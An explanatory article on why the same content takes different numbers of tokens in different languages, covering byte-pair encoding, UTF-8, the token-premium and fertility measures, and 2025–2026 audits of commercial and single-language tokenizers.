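# Unequal token counts across languages and their effects on cost, training and model behavior

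## How tokenizers split text and how language gaps are measured

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The program that splits text into tokens is called the tokenizer. The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports differences of up to fifteen times.

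The list of tokens has to be fixed because the model is a numerical function. Each token has a number, and the network stores one learned vector for each number. At each step of generating text, the network computes a probability for every token on the list. A token added after training starts with untrained parameters.

No list of whole words can cover all text, because it will miss misspellings and names such as Cottonshopeburnfoot, an example that Petrov and colleagues use. Machine translation researchers ran into this problem early because their models held 30,000 to 50,000 words, while German speakers freely build compounds such as *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage*, a sewage treatment plant. Single characters would cover everything but make sequences very long. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, the attention step relates every token to every other, so doubling the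 sequence length roughly quadruples the computation in that step. Most tokenizers therefore keep common words whole and split rarer ones into parts.

### Building a vocabulary by hand

The usual way to choose the parts is byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a data-compression method. BPE starts with single characters. It counts every adjacent pair in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats. The developer sets only the number of merges, and the finished vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one entry per merge.

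Take an invented corpus of 25 words, 22 of them English and 3 Swahili. It contains *the* ten times, *this* five times, *is* four times, *sea* three times, and *hii*, *ni* and *bahari* once each. (*Hii ni bahari* means "this is the sea".) These words use nine different letters. If the vocabulary has room for fifteen entries, that leaves six merges:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New entry |
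|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 15 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 10 | the |
| 3 | i + s | 9 | is |
| 4 | th + is | 5 | this |
| 5 | s + e | 3 | se |
| 6 | se + a | 3 | sea |

(At merge 5 the pair e + a is just as frequent, and either choice leads to *sea*.)

Once the list is full, the tokenizer encodes a text by splitting it into letters and applying the six merges in the order of the table. "This is the sea", in lower case, becomes 4 tokens, one per word. "Hii ni bahari" becomes 11, one per letter, because none of the merges applies to it.

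Merging t and h also lowers the rank of a merge that would help Swahili. At the start, the pair h + i occurs six times, five times in *this* and once in *hii*, so it ranks fairly high. After t and h merge, the h in *this* is part of the token *th*, and h + i occurs only once. Eight further merges would turn the three Swahili words into single tokens. Each would shorten the corpus by one token, while the first English merge shortened it by fifteen. In a real corpus, pairs from many thousands of rarer English words would also be merged first.

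Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, attribute the bias to the BPE rule itself. BPE is designed to compress the training text as a whole, so when vocabulary space is limited, the entries go to the languages that make up most of that text. Odd strings get their own tokens in the same way. Petrov and colleagues found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from an online store's software, and another for the Japanese name of the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, while the common Japanese character for "to say" took three tokens.

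No merge in the toy example joined two words. Sennrich and colleagues ruled out such merges for efficiency, so that the procedure could run on a list of words and their frequencies instead of the running text. Most BPE tokenizers still first cut the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation, and merge only within those chunks. Because of this first step, called pre-tokenization, a text needs at least one token per chunk, however large the vocabulary grows.

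When tokens cannot cross spaces, the minimum token count for the same sentence varies by language. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a news sentence about a medical invention in three languages. Split at spaces, it has 43 words in English, 44 in Scottish Gaelic and 28 in Finnish.

### Bytes underneath the letters

The toy vocabulary started from nine letters. Starting from the characters of all the world's scripts would require many thousands, so most current tokenizers instead start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) sets out the present form of UTF-8, a standard that assigns each character a sequence of one to four bytes. The length depends on the character's number in Unicode, the universal catalogue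 of characters.

| Bytes per character | Unicode numbers (hexadecimal) | Characters in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 to 007F | Unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation |
| 2 | 0080 to 07FF | Most accented Latin letters; Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters |
| 3 | 0800 to FFFF | Devanagari (used for Hindi), Ethiopic (used for Amharic), most Chinese characters, Korean syllables |
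| 4 | 10000 to 10FFFF | Most emoji, rare Chinese characters |

The Korean name for the Korean language, one of Yergeau's examples, takes nine bytes for three characters, while the English word "Korean" takes six bytes for six letters. Some Latin-script languages also use three-byte letters, such as Yoruba's ẹ and ọ, which have a dot below.

A byte-level tokenizer starts with an entry for each of the 256 byte values, so it can encode any text. It then runs BPE, which soon adds entries for characters that are frequent in the training text, followed by frequent sequences of characters. A character from a script that barely appears in the training text gets no entry, so the tokenizer encodes it byte by byte. This is why the Japanese character for "to say" took three tokens in GPT-2.

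Petrov and colleagues give a more extreme case from Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three marks, encoded as four Unicode characters totaling twelve bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer split it into nine tokens, compared with one for English "you". Three of the four characters begin with the same two bytes, and the vocabulary had an entry for that pair, which reduced the count from twelve to nine.

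A text thus has at most as many tokens as bytes, and the actual count depends on how many merges the vocabulary holds for its script. A Chinese character takes three bytes, but a vocabulary with enough Chinese entries can encode a word of two or three characters as a single token.

### The token premium

The measure that follows most directly from all this is the token premium. It is the number of tokens that a text takes in one language, divided by the number that the same text takes in English:

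$$P(L) = \frac{N(L)}{N(\text{English})}$$

Here *N* is the total token count over the whole text. In the toy example, the premium of Swahili is 11 / 4 = 2.75. A premium depends on both the language and the tokenizer, so another vocabulary would give a different figure. A low premium does not prove that a language needs few tokens, since splitting English into more tokens lowers the ratio even if the other language's count stays the same.

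The formula requires texts with the same content in both languages. Finnish and English news archives, for example, differ in topic and style as well as language. Researchers therefore count tokens in parallel text, which is the same content in several languages. FLORES-200 contains about 2,000 sentences translated by humans into 200 languages. NTREX-128 contains 1,997 English news sentences with 128 professional translations, and *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) uses it to compare current tokenizers. For languages missing from both collections, researchers can use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is available in hundreds of languages, although its legal prose is a poor sample of everyday writing.

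Small choices in how tokens are counted can change the result. Serval divides the total token count in a language by the total in English, as in the formula above, rather than averaging the ratios of individual sentences. Suppose one sentence takes 2 tokens in English and 6 in another language, and a second takes 40 and 60. The average of the two ratios is 2.25, but dividing the totals, 66 by 42, gives a premium of 1.57. The second figure better reflects cost because bills are based on total tokens.

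Unknown characters can make token counts misleading. Some tokenizers cannot fall back on bytes, so they replace any text they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token. This loses the text but lowers the token count, making the tokenizer look more efficient than it is. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found that Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer, replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way. The paper leaves those figures out of its comparison.

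The choice of translation also affects token counts. Câmara counted two independent Brazilian Portuguese versions of the Declaration with one tokenizer and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15, so a gap of a few hundredths between two languages means little on a text this short. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that FLORES is biased too, because every version is a translation from English, and translators' habits and uneven quality affect the counts.

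### Fertility, and why it can mislead

Many studies report a different quantity, fertility, which is the average number of tokens per word:

$$F(L) = \frac{N(L)}{W(L)}$$

where *W* is the number of words. Fertility needs no translation, and it works well for comparing two tokenizers on one text, because the words stay the same. Across languages it runs into trouble. Arnett and colleagues decline to use it on the ground that linguists have no accepted definition of a word. English puts a space in "ice cream", which otherwise behaves like one word, and Chinese has no spaces between words at all. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, in an example they quote, has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Imagine a tokenizer that cuts this word into six pieces and gives each of the six English words one token. Fertility is then six in Inuktitut and one in English, although both sentences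 take exactly six tokens.

The general relation takes one line of algebra. By the definition of fertility, the token count in any language is *F* × *W*. Putting this into the formula for the premium gives

$$P(L) = \frac{F(L)\,W(L)}{F(\text{English})\,W(\text{English})} = \frac{F(L)}{F(\text{English})} \times \frac{W(L)}{W(\text{English})}$$

The premium is the fertility ratio times the word-count ratio. In the toy example, the Swahili sentence has three words and a fertility of 11 / 3, or 3.67, while the English sentence has four words and a fertility of 1. The product, 3.67 × 0.75, is again 2.75. Because *W* cancels out of the product, the premium, unlike the fertility ratio, does not depend on how words are counted.

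An invented example with larger numbers shows more clearly how much the two can differ. A text of 1,000 English words takes 600 long words in language A and 1,300 short words in language B.

| | Words | Tokens | Fertility | Fertility ratio | Word-count ratio | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language A | 600 | 1,800 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
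| Language B | 1,300 | 1,950 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.56 |

The true surcharge is 44 percent for language A and 56 percent for language B. Estimating it from the fertility ratio would give 140 percent for A and 20 percent for B, wrongly making A the more expensive language.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) defines "premium" as a ratio of fertilities (tokens per word) and interprets it as how many times more tokens speakers need to express the same meaning. This interpretation is correct only when the texts being compared have the same number of words. For o200k_base, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, Somide reports premiums of 2.26 for Zulu and 1.85 for Yoruba. Câmara divides token counts for the same tokenizer and gets 1.62 for Zulu and 3.14 for Yoruba, so the two methods rank the languages in opposite order.

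Somide used FLORES and Câmara used the Declaration. If both had used the same text, dividing one figure by the other would give the word-count ratio, which would be 0.72 for Zulu and 1.70 for Yoruba. The Zulu value is about as expected, since a Zulu verb carries its subject, tense and object in one written word. The Yoruba value looks too high for word counts alone. Another audit that Câmara cites, also using o200k_base, put Yoruba at 2.37 on programming lessons, so Yoruba's figure evidently varies a good deal from text to text. These numbers are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the formula.

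Using bytes instead of words does not solve the problem. Somide also reports bytes per token and calls it fairer across scripts, but Arnett and colleagues reject it for comparisons between languages because the same content takes different numbers of bytes in different languages. Their objection seems right. A token that covers two Devanagari characters covers six bytes, while one that covers the English word "bank" covers four, so the Hindi token scores higher on bytes per token even when it carries less of the sentence.

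### Where token counts enter

Providers charge for each token a model processes or generates. In a language that needs more tokens for the same content, less content fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, and a limit on output tokens cuts answers short sooner. During training, developers measure a model's prediction error, or loss, on each token. Whether they sum or average these losses affects languages whose text is split into more tokens. Reward models, which score answers to guide another model's training, also process text as tokens, and some tend to score longer answers higher regardless of quality.

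## Token counts for the same text on the tokenizers of 2026

Petrov and colleagues found the fifteenfold gap they reported in 2023 by running the sentences of FLORES-200, in all 200 languages, through 17 tokenizers and comparing the token counts. That figure is for Shan on cl100k_base, the tokenizer that GPT-4 and ChatGPT used at the time. On that tokenizer, Portuguese was closest to English, with 1.48 times as many tokens, while Arabic had 3.04 times as many and Burmese 11.70. The gaps were larger on GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a smaller vocabulary. There, the closest language to English was Pangasinan, from the Philippines, at 1.66 times as many tokens, and Shan had 18.76 times as many.

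Even in Portuguese, a short sentence can take noticeably more tokens than its English equivalent. "Have a great day!" takes five tokens on GPT-4's tokenizer, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. "Tenha um ótimo dia!" also has four words but takes eight tokens, because the tokenizer splits *Tenha* and *ótimo* into pieces.

Building the vocabulary around a language other than English mostly shifts the extra tokens to other languages, including English. English takes 1.20 times as many tokens as French with the tokenizer of CamemBERT, a French model, and 2.60 times as many as Chinese with that of RoCBert, a Chinese model. MuRIL, a model for 16 Indian languages and English, comes much closer to parity. All but one of its Indian languages take between 1.01 and 1.35 times as many tokens as English, and Kashmiri takes 1.75 times as many. Across a wider set of languages, each of the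 17 tokenizers, including the deliberately multilingual ones, uses at least four times as many tokens for some language as for another.

Tokenizers have changed less often than models since 2023. DeepSeek V4 produces the same token counts as DeepSeek V3, and Mistral's current models produce the same counts as its older Mistral Nemo. A vocabulary from 2024 can therefore still determine how many tokens a user pays for in 2026.

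### Seven tokenizers on the same news

Serval published the broadest recent table of token premiums in September 2026. He counted the tokens in the English news sentences of NTREX-128 and in 124 of their translations on six public tokenizers, and added French and Chinese counts for Claude. The table here gives a selection of his results. Tekken is Mistral's tokenizer, Gemma 3 is an open model from Google, and "Claude 5" is the tokenizer shared by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1.

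| Premium over English | French | Spanish | German | Italian | Chinese (simplified) | Arabic | Hindi | Wolof | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k (OpenAI) | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 1.78 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 1.56 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 1.79 | 6.27 |
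| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 1.75 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 2.43 |
| Tekken | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 14.32 |
| Claude 5 | 1.45 | – | – | – | 1.15 | – | – | – | – |

Depending on the tokenizer, French has the ninth to 24th lowest token count of the 124 translations, and the median translation takes 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English. Chinese takes fewer tokens than French on every tokenizer except Tekken, and fewer than English on DeepSeek's.

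The token count for Hindi and Khmer text depends heavily on the tokenizer. The six public tokenizers all encode the English text in 52,000 to 54,000 tokens, so their premiums can be compared in place of token counts. Hindi text takes about 70 percent fewer tokens on Gemma 3 than on Qwen3, and Khmer text takes nearly six times as many on Tekken as on Gemma 3.

Khmer's ratio of 14.32 on Tekken is probably close to the worst possible for a byte-level tokenizer. In English news, one token covers four or five characters, counting spaces. A Khmer character takes three bytes, so if the Khmer translation has about as many characters as the English, encoding it one byte at a time would produce twelve to fifteen tokens for each English token. Tekken's vocabulary therefore seems to contain almost no useful Khmer entries.

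Serval resampled the 123 source documents 2,000 times and got narrow error margins for French and Chinese, at most 2.3 percentage points either way. The margins account for how the result might vary with a different selection of similar news stories, but not with other kinds of text, such as contracts or chat messages.

### Claude's lower premium and higher count

Claude's French premium of 1.45 is in the middle of the range, but its token counts are high. The English corpus takes 84,000 tokens on Claude, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 on the other six tokenizers, and the French translation takes 122,000, compared with 71,000 on Tekken. Claude's Chinese premium is only 1.15, but that works out to about 97,000 tokens, compared with 75,000 on Tekken, which has the highest Chinese premium of the seven.

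Anthropic does not publish this tokenizer, so Serval sent the sentences to the company's free token-counting service. The service adds a fixed number of tokens for each message's wrapper. To find that number, he submitted each of seven texts once, twice over and three times over. Each repetition adds only the text's own tokens, so he could subtract those to get the wrapper, which was seven tokens every time. Anthropic describes the service's counts as estimates, but they would have to be very far off to explain a difference of this size.

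The premium hides the difference because Claude's own English count, by which it divides, is high too. Serval's counts for another set, 1,000 parallel sentences from the Universal Dependencies collection, show how far a ranking by premium can depart from a ranking by tokens:

| | English tokens | French tokens | French premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| o200k | 22,999 | 29,826 | 1.30 |
| Tekken | 23,868 | 29,707 | 1.24 |
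| Llama 3 | 23,219 | 35,162 | 1.51 |
| Claude 5 | 36,578 | 52,059 | 1.42 |

The ratio of French to English tokens is lower on Claude than on Llama 3, but the French text takes 48 percent more tokens on Claude. Claude even uses more tokens for the English sentences than Llama 3 uses for the French ones.

The premium shows whether a French customer pays more than an English one for the same service. Someone choosing between two services needs each service's token count for the same document, multiplied by its price per token. The French sentences in the table would cost the same on Claude and Llama 3 only if Claude's price per token were 32 percent lower. Comparing context windows also requires actual token counts.

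The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a company replaces its tokenizer. Serval puts the French premium of the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 1.57, so the newer tokenizer lowered it. But *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 post by Playcode, which sells AI coding tools, reports that a code file grew from 898 tokens on Claude's previous tokenizer to 1,178 on the new one. The same file takes 681 tokens on o200k. Playcode found a smaller ratio of Claude to o200k tokens on English prose, about 1.4, compared with 1.6 on Serval's news text.

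### Which tokenizers the newest models use

Serval's OpenAI column covers the GPT-4o and GPT-5 families, and his Google column covers Gemma 3, which shares its tokenizer with Gemini 2.0. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, tested later models. He sent 3,000 sentences in English and four Nordic languages through the newest flagships as of 1 November 2026 and counted the tokens that each provider billed. On FLORES text, the premiums for six of the nine flagships were:

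| | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Claude has the lowest Swedish token count in this table relative to its own English count. But if it uses 1.6 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 for English, as it does compared with o200k on Serval's news, it also uses about 1.6 times as many for Swedish.

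Silfverström puts GPT-6.1's vocabulary at about 200,000 entries. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico gives 200,019 for o200k_base, so OpenAI may well have kept the same tokenizer from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1, though a similar vocabulary size does not prove it. Mistral Large 4 still uses Tekken. Gemini 4's billed counts show the token premium in four languages but do not identify the tokenizer, and Serval's table has no Nordic language to compare them with.

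GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after all of these counts were made. Changing a model's vocabulary requires training at least a new set of token vectors, so a minor release probably keeps the old vocabulary. The figures for GPT-6.1 and Claude's fifth generation are therefore the best available guess at their token counts.

Tekken's European origin does not help it much with Scandinavian languages. Silfverström found that it has about 50 percent more entries with French letters such as é and ç than OpenAI's vocabulary, but about the same number with å, ä or ö. Viking, an open model built for Nordic text, has almost ten times as many entries with these Nordic letters and needs only about 5 percent more tokens for Swedish than for English.

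Smaller European languages take more tokens than their larger neighbors for the same text. Serval found that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 20 percent more tokens in Occitan than in French, 45 percent more in Breton and 90 percent more in Walloon. He considers these figures rough estimates because he checked only that the paragraphs matched, not the sentences.

### Audits of about 200 languages

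The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research published a wider audit in the same month as Serval's. LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026) describes the coalition as an interdisciplinary group that works for underrepresented languages. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the audit's results from a report by the magazine Rest of World. According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), among the internet's twenty most used languages, the one that needs the most tokens takes 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one that needs the fewest. Across 200 languages, the ratio reaches 17 on one model.

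These figures are third-hand, and they compare the language that needs the most tokens with the one that needs the fewest, which need not be English. The range of 1.5 to 5 presumably runs from the most even model to the least even. Serval's table supports that reading, since the ratio across English and the seven most widely used languages in the table is 1.5 on Gemma 3 and 4.6 on Qwen3. A maximum of 17 is also plausible, since Khmer alone reaches 14 on Tekken.

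The Coalition also found that a language's number of speakers affects its token count less than one might expect. Asturian has few speakers and does not appear in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but it needs relatively few tokens because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that do appear there, IT之家 reports.

*Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025) compares more than 200 languages using tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. It similarly concludes that Latin-script languages are consistently tokenized more efficiently, while languages in other scripts or with complex word forms often take three to five times as many tokens as English.

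This quickly became outdated as a rule about scripts. In Serval's table, Arabic is at 1.43 and Hindi at 1.61 on o200k, no higher than Wolof, a West African language in Latin script, at 1.62. Newer vocabularies have greatly reduced token counts for widely spoken languages in non-Latin scripts, but Khmer is still high at 3.24.

### The "Inherited Weights" audit

Câmara's counts show that change on a single text. He counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Declaration in 31 languages on seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's older cl100k_base and its successor o200k_base. From the older tokenizer to the newer one, Hindi fell from 5.41 to 1.53, Bengali from 6.11 to 1.69 and Tamil from 9.55 to 2.31. Hausa improved much less, from 2.96 to 2.15, and Amharic fell from 9.99 to 6.76.

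Amharic fits Câmara's conclusion that the languages furthest from English remain furthest, but Tamil, which started with almost as high a premium, has lost most of it. The newest commercial vocabulary is not always the best one, since Amharic has a premium of 3.83 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

Tucano, the Brazilian tokenizer with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has lower premiums than all six other tokenizers for 11 of the 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South in Câmara's sample. Guarani, spoken mainly in Paraguay, has a premium of 1.61 on Tucano and 2.11 on o200k_base. Câmara takes this to mean that a Portuguese vocabulary needs fewer tokens for such languages.

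The premiums do not support that, for the same reason that Claude's French premium misleads. Each one divides by the tokenizer's own English count, and Tucano handles English poorly. Portuguese has a premium of 0.64 there, so English takes 1 / 0.64, or 1.56, times as many tokens as Portuguese. With Portuguese as the yardstick, the order reverses:

$$\text{Tucano: } \frac{1.61}{0.64} \approx 2.5 \qquad\qquad \text{o200k\_base: } \frac{2.11}{1.15} \approx 1.8$$

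Guarani could still take fewer tokens on Tucano in absolute terms, but only if Tucano encoded Portuguese in at least 27 percent fewer tokens than o200k_base does. That is a lot to expect, since a tokenizer that Serval designed for French used only 11 percent fewer tokens on French text than o200k. The raw counts that Câmara has deposited alongside the paper would show whether Guarani takes fewer tokens on Tucano.

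Unknown tokens distort premiums more crudely. Suppose a tokenizer with no Devanagari letters replaces each word of a ten-word Hindi sentence with one unknown token, and the English version takes twelve tokens. The premium is then 0.83, even though the model cannot read the Hindi text. Petrov and colleagues excluded any language in which more than 10 percent of the characters became unknown. For FlanT5, a Google model, this removed 42 percent of the languages. The remaining premiums ran from 1.37 to 3.41. That range looks far fairer than GPT-4's maximum of fifteen, but the comparison is misleading because so many languages are missing.

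### The same tokenizer on different texts

Several of these audits use the same tokenizers, so their results also show how much a premium depends on the text. The cl100k_base figures below are from Petrov and colleagues for FLORES and from Câmara for the Declaration. The o200k_base figures are from Serval for news and from Câmara for the Declaration.

| | cl100k_base, FLORES | cl100k_base, Declaration | o200k_base, news | o200k_base, Declaration |
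|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| German | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Spanish | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.91 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 2.72 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| Vietnamese | 2.45 | 4.45 | – | 3.56 |

The premiums for French, German and Spanish hardly change between texts. Silfverström's Nordic figures are also steady, with Swedish taking 32 to 68 percent more tokens than English on FLORES and 29 to 64 percent more on news. Chinese and Arabic have lower premiums on the Declaration than on the news with both tokenizers, and the difference for Arabic is large enough to change the ranking. On o200k_base, Arabic has a higher premium than French in the news but a lower one than Spanish in the Declaration. A premium of 6 or 14 indicates a real problem on any text, but a difference of 0.2 between two languages may disappear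 on another text.

Legal style can hardly add two whole points to the premium for Vietnamese, so the likely cause there is how the file stores accented letters. Unicode allows a letter such as ế to be a single character or a plain *e* followed by separate accent marks. The two look the same on screen, but the second form has more characters and matches fewer vocabulary entries. Qwen's tokenizer joins such marks to their letters before it splits the text, and on the same articles Qwen 2.5 gives Vietnamese a premium of 1.47, compared with 4.07 on DeepSeek. Câmara's figure of 3.56 for Vietnamese on o200k_base therefore probably reflects the file more than the language, though he lists Vietnamese among the languages that the tokenizer still handles badly.

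Spelling conventions have a similar effect in Tahitian. Serval found premiums of 2.1 to 2.4 on news, but Tahitian took about 3.3 times as many tokens as English on the Declaration. He points to the *okina*, the letter for a glottal stop, which the Declaration text writes as an apostrophe. Tokenizers tend to cut at apostrophes, which splits the words into more tokens.

Technical text usually mixes a human language with material that is the same in every language. In 2026, Roy, Roy and Patel measured three tokenizers on Python lessons in five languages. They put Yoruba at 2.37, compared with Câmara's 3.14 on the Declaration. For Bengali, Câmara cites their figure of 1.56 on o200k_base, compared with his own 1.69.

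Shared code would pull premiums down in this way. If a share *c* of the English tokens is code that stays the same in translation, and the prose has premium *p*, the premium for the whole text is

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,p$$

If a third of the lesson were code, Yoruba's ratio of 3.14 would fall to 2.43, close to the measured value. Bengali's would fall from 1.69 to 1.46, somewhat below the measured 1.56, so code cannot be the whole explanation. Code can narrow the gap considerably in requests to a coding assistant. If a Swedish programmer's prose takes 1.35 times as many tokens as English, but four-fifths of each request is code, the requests take only about 7 percent more tokens than they would in English.

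## Seven thousand single-language tokenizers and the sources of the gap

The usual explanation for token premiums is that companies build their vocabularies mostly from English text, so English words take most of the entries, as in the toy example with Swahili. If this were the whole explanation, the gap would disappear once every language had its own vocabulary built from the same amount of text.

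Arnett and colleagues tested this in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. They trained separate tokenizers for each of 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text per language and the same software and vocabulary sizes. Each tokenizer then encoded its own language's version of FLORES-200. Although no languages shared a vocabulary, token counts still differed widely at every vocabulary size from 8,192 to 262,144.

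The total of about 7,000 tokenizers comes from varying the method, with some built using BPE and others using Unigram. Unigram starts with a large list of candidate pieces and removes entries until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Both methods left wide gaps between languages, and BPE produced slightly fewer tokens. Commercial developers train tokenizers on far more than 300 megabytes of text, but the small amount does not seem to have distorted the results, since the English tokenizers compressed text about as well as those of three open models, OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM.

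### Byte premiums

Equal file sizes do not guarantee equal content, because some languages take more bytes to write the same thing. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call this ratio the byte premium:

$$BP(L) = \frac{B(L)}{B(\text{English})}$$

Here *B* is the number of UTF-8 bytes in a text with the same content. They computed its ratio to the English value for 1,155 languages, including French (1.17), Hindi (2.37), Georgian (4.34) and Burmese (5.10). By this measure, a gigabyte of Georgian holds as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

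The byte premium is the product of two ratios, bytes per character and characters per text, each relative to English. These ratios can offset each other. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, but a Chinese text has fewer characters than its English equivalent. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) report that the average FLORES sentence is 124 bytes long in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali.

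Some of the published values are rough. Irish has a byte premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although the two languages are closely related and both use Latin letters. The difference probably comes from the sentence pairs used to calculate the values. The published value for Burmese is 5.10, but Petrov and colleagues found 3.51 on FLORES.

A byte premium depends only on the language, the text and UTF-8, so it is the same for every model. A token premium also depends on how many bytes the average token covers. If *b* is the number of bytes per token, then

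$$P(L) = BP(L) \times \frac{b(\text{English})}{b(L)}$$

For a tokenizer that makes no merges, every token is one byte and the two premiums are equal. Merges can push the token premium above or below the byte premium. Câmara's token premiums for Hindi were 5.41 on cl100k_base and 1.53 on o200k_base. With a byte premium of 2.37, the average Hindi token covered less than half as many bytes as an English one on the older tokenizer, and about one and a half times as many on the newer one. (These are approximations, since the byte and token figures come from different texts.)

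Ordinary file compression also shrinks the gap. Arnett and colleagues found in the 2024 paper that gzip reduces a byte premium of 4.0 to about 1.7. Many of the extra bytes are repetitive, like the two bytes that begin three of the four characters in the Shan word for "you". BPE removes the same kind of repetition if the vocabulary has room for the script.

Results from the single-language tokenizers support this. When Arnett and colleagues adjusted the amount of training text by each language's byte premium, to give every language roughly the same content, token counts did not measurably change. A one-point increase in byte premium, about the difference between English and Greek, was associated with 3.7 percent fewer tokens.

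Latin-script languages needed more tokens than languages written in Cyrillic or the rarer scripts, the reverse of the usual pattern on commercial tokenizers. This is probably because many Latin-script languages use more spaces.

### Which traits predict the token count

To look for other causes, Arnett and colleagues tested how well various traits predicted a language's token count. The table gives the share of the variation between languages that each trait accounts for on its own, at three vocabulary sizes.

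| Trait | 16,384 entries | 65,536 entries | 262,144 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training and test text | 0.315 | 0.239 | 0.442 |
| Average length of the tokens used | 0.403 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Share of spaces in the text | 0.019 | 0.157 | 0.247 |
| Number of different characters | 0.130 | 0.034 | 0.061 |
| Text length in characters, relative to English | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Byte premium | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
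| Number of distinct speech sounds | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The traits overlap, so their shares can't be added together. At 65,536 entries, the top three together account for 0.297 of the variation, leaving about 70 percent unexplained. Token length is also a weak explanation, because saying that tokens are longer is another way of saying that there are fewer of them.

The share of spaces is more informative, because it affects token counts more as the vocabulary grows. A small vocabulary splits most words into pieces, so the number of words has little effect on the count. With a larger vocabulary, more words become single tokens, and the count can't fall below the number of words because pre-tokenization prevents tokens from spanning them. This favors languages with long words and few spaces, such as Finnish.

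The number of different characters in a language matters mainly at the smallest vocabulary size in the table, 16,384 entries. A vocabulary of that size fills up quickly in a language with thousands of characters, such as Chinese.

Overlap between training and test text looks like the strongest cause at the two larger vocabulary sizes, which would suggest that the training data was poor or unsuitable. Arnett and colleagues tested this on seven languages with especially high token counts: Cebuano, Khmer, Luxembourgish, Mandarin Chinese, Maltese, Japanese and Burmese. They trained new tokenizers on translations matched with English, so the content was the same in both languages. Token counts fell by only about 1 percent on average, mostly at the smallest vocabulary size.

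Differences in subject matter therefore explain little of the gap. The test is less conclusive about overlap, because the new training text did not raise it by a statistically significant amount. The overlap measure counts the vocabulary entries that also occur in the test text, so it may partly reflect how varied the test text's tokens are.

### A vocabulary size for each language

Giving every language a larger vocabulary lowers all the token counts but does not bring them closer together. The variance in counts across languages did not differ significantly between the smallest and largest vocabularies.

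Larger vocabularies also reduce token counts when languages share a tokenizer. Brahma, Karthika and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, trained joint BPE tokenizers for 17 Indian languages. As the vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 256,000 entries, the average fell from 2.19 to 1.57 tokens per word, and each doubling reduced it by slightly less than the one before.

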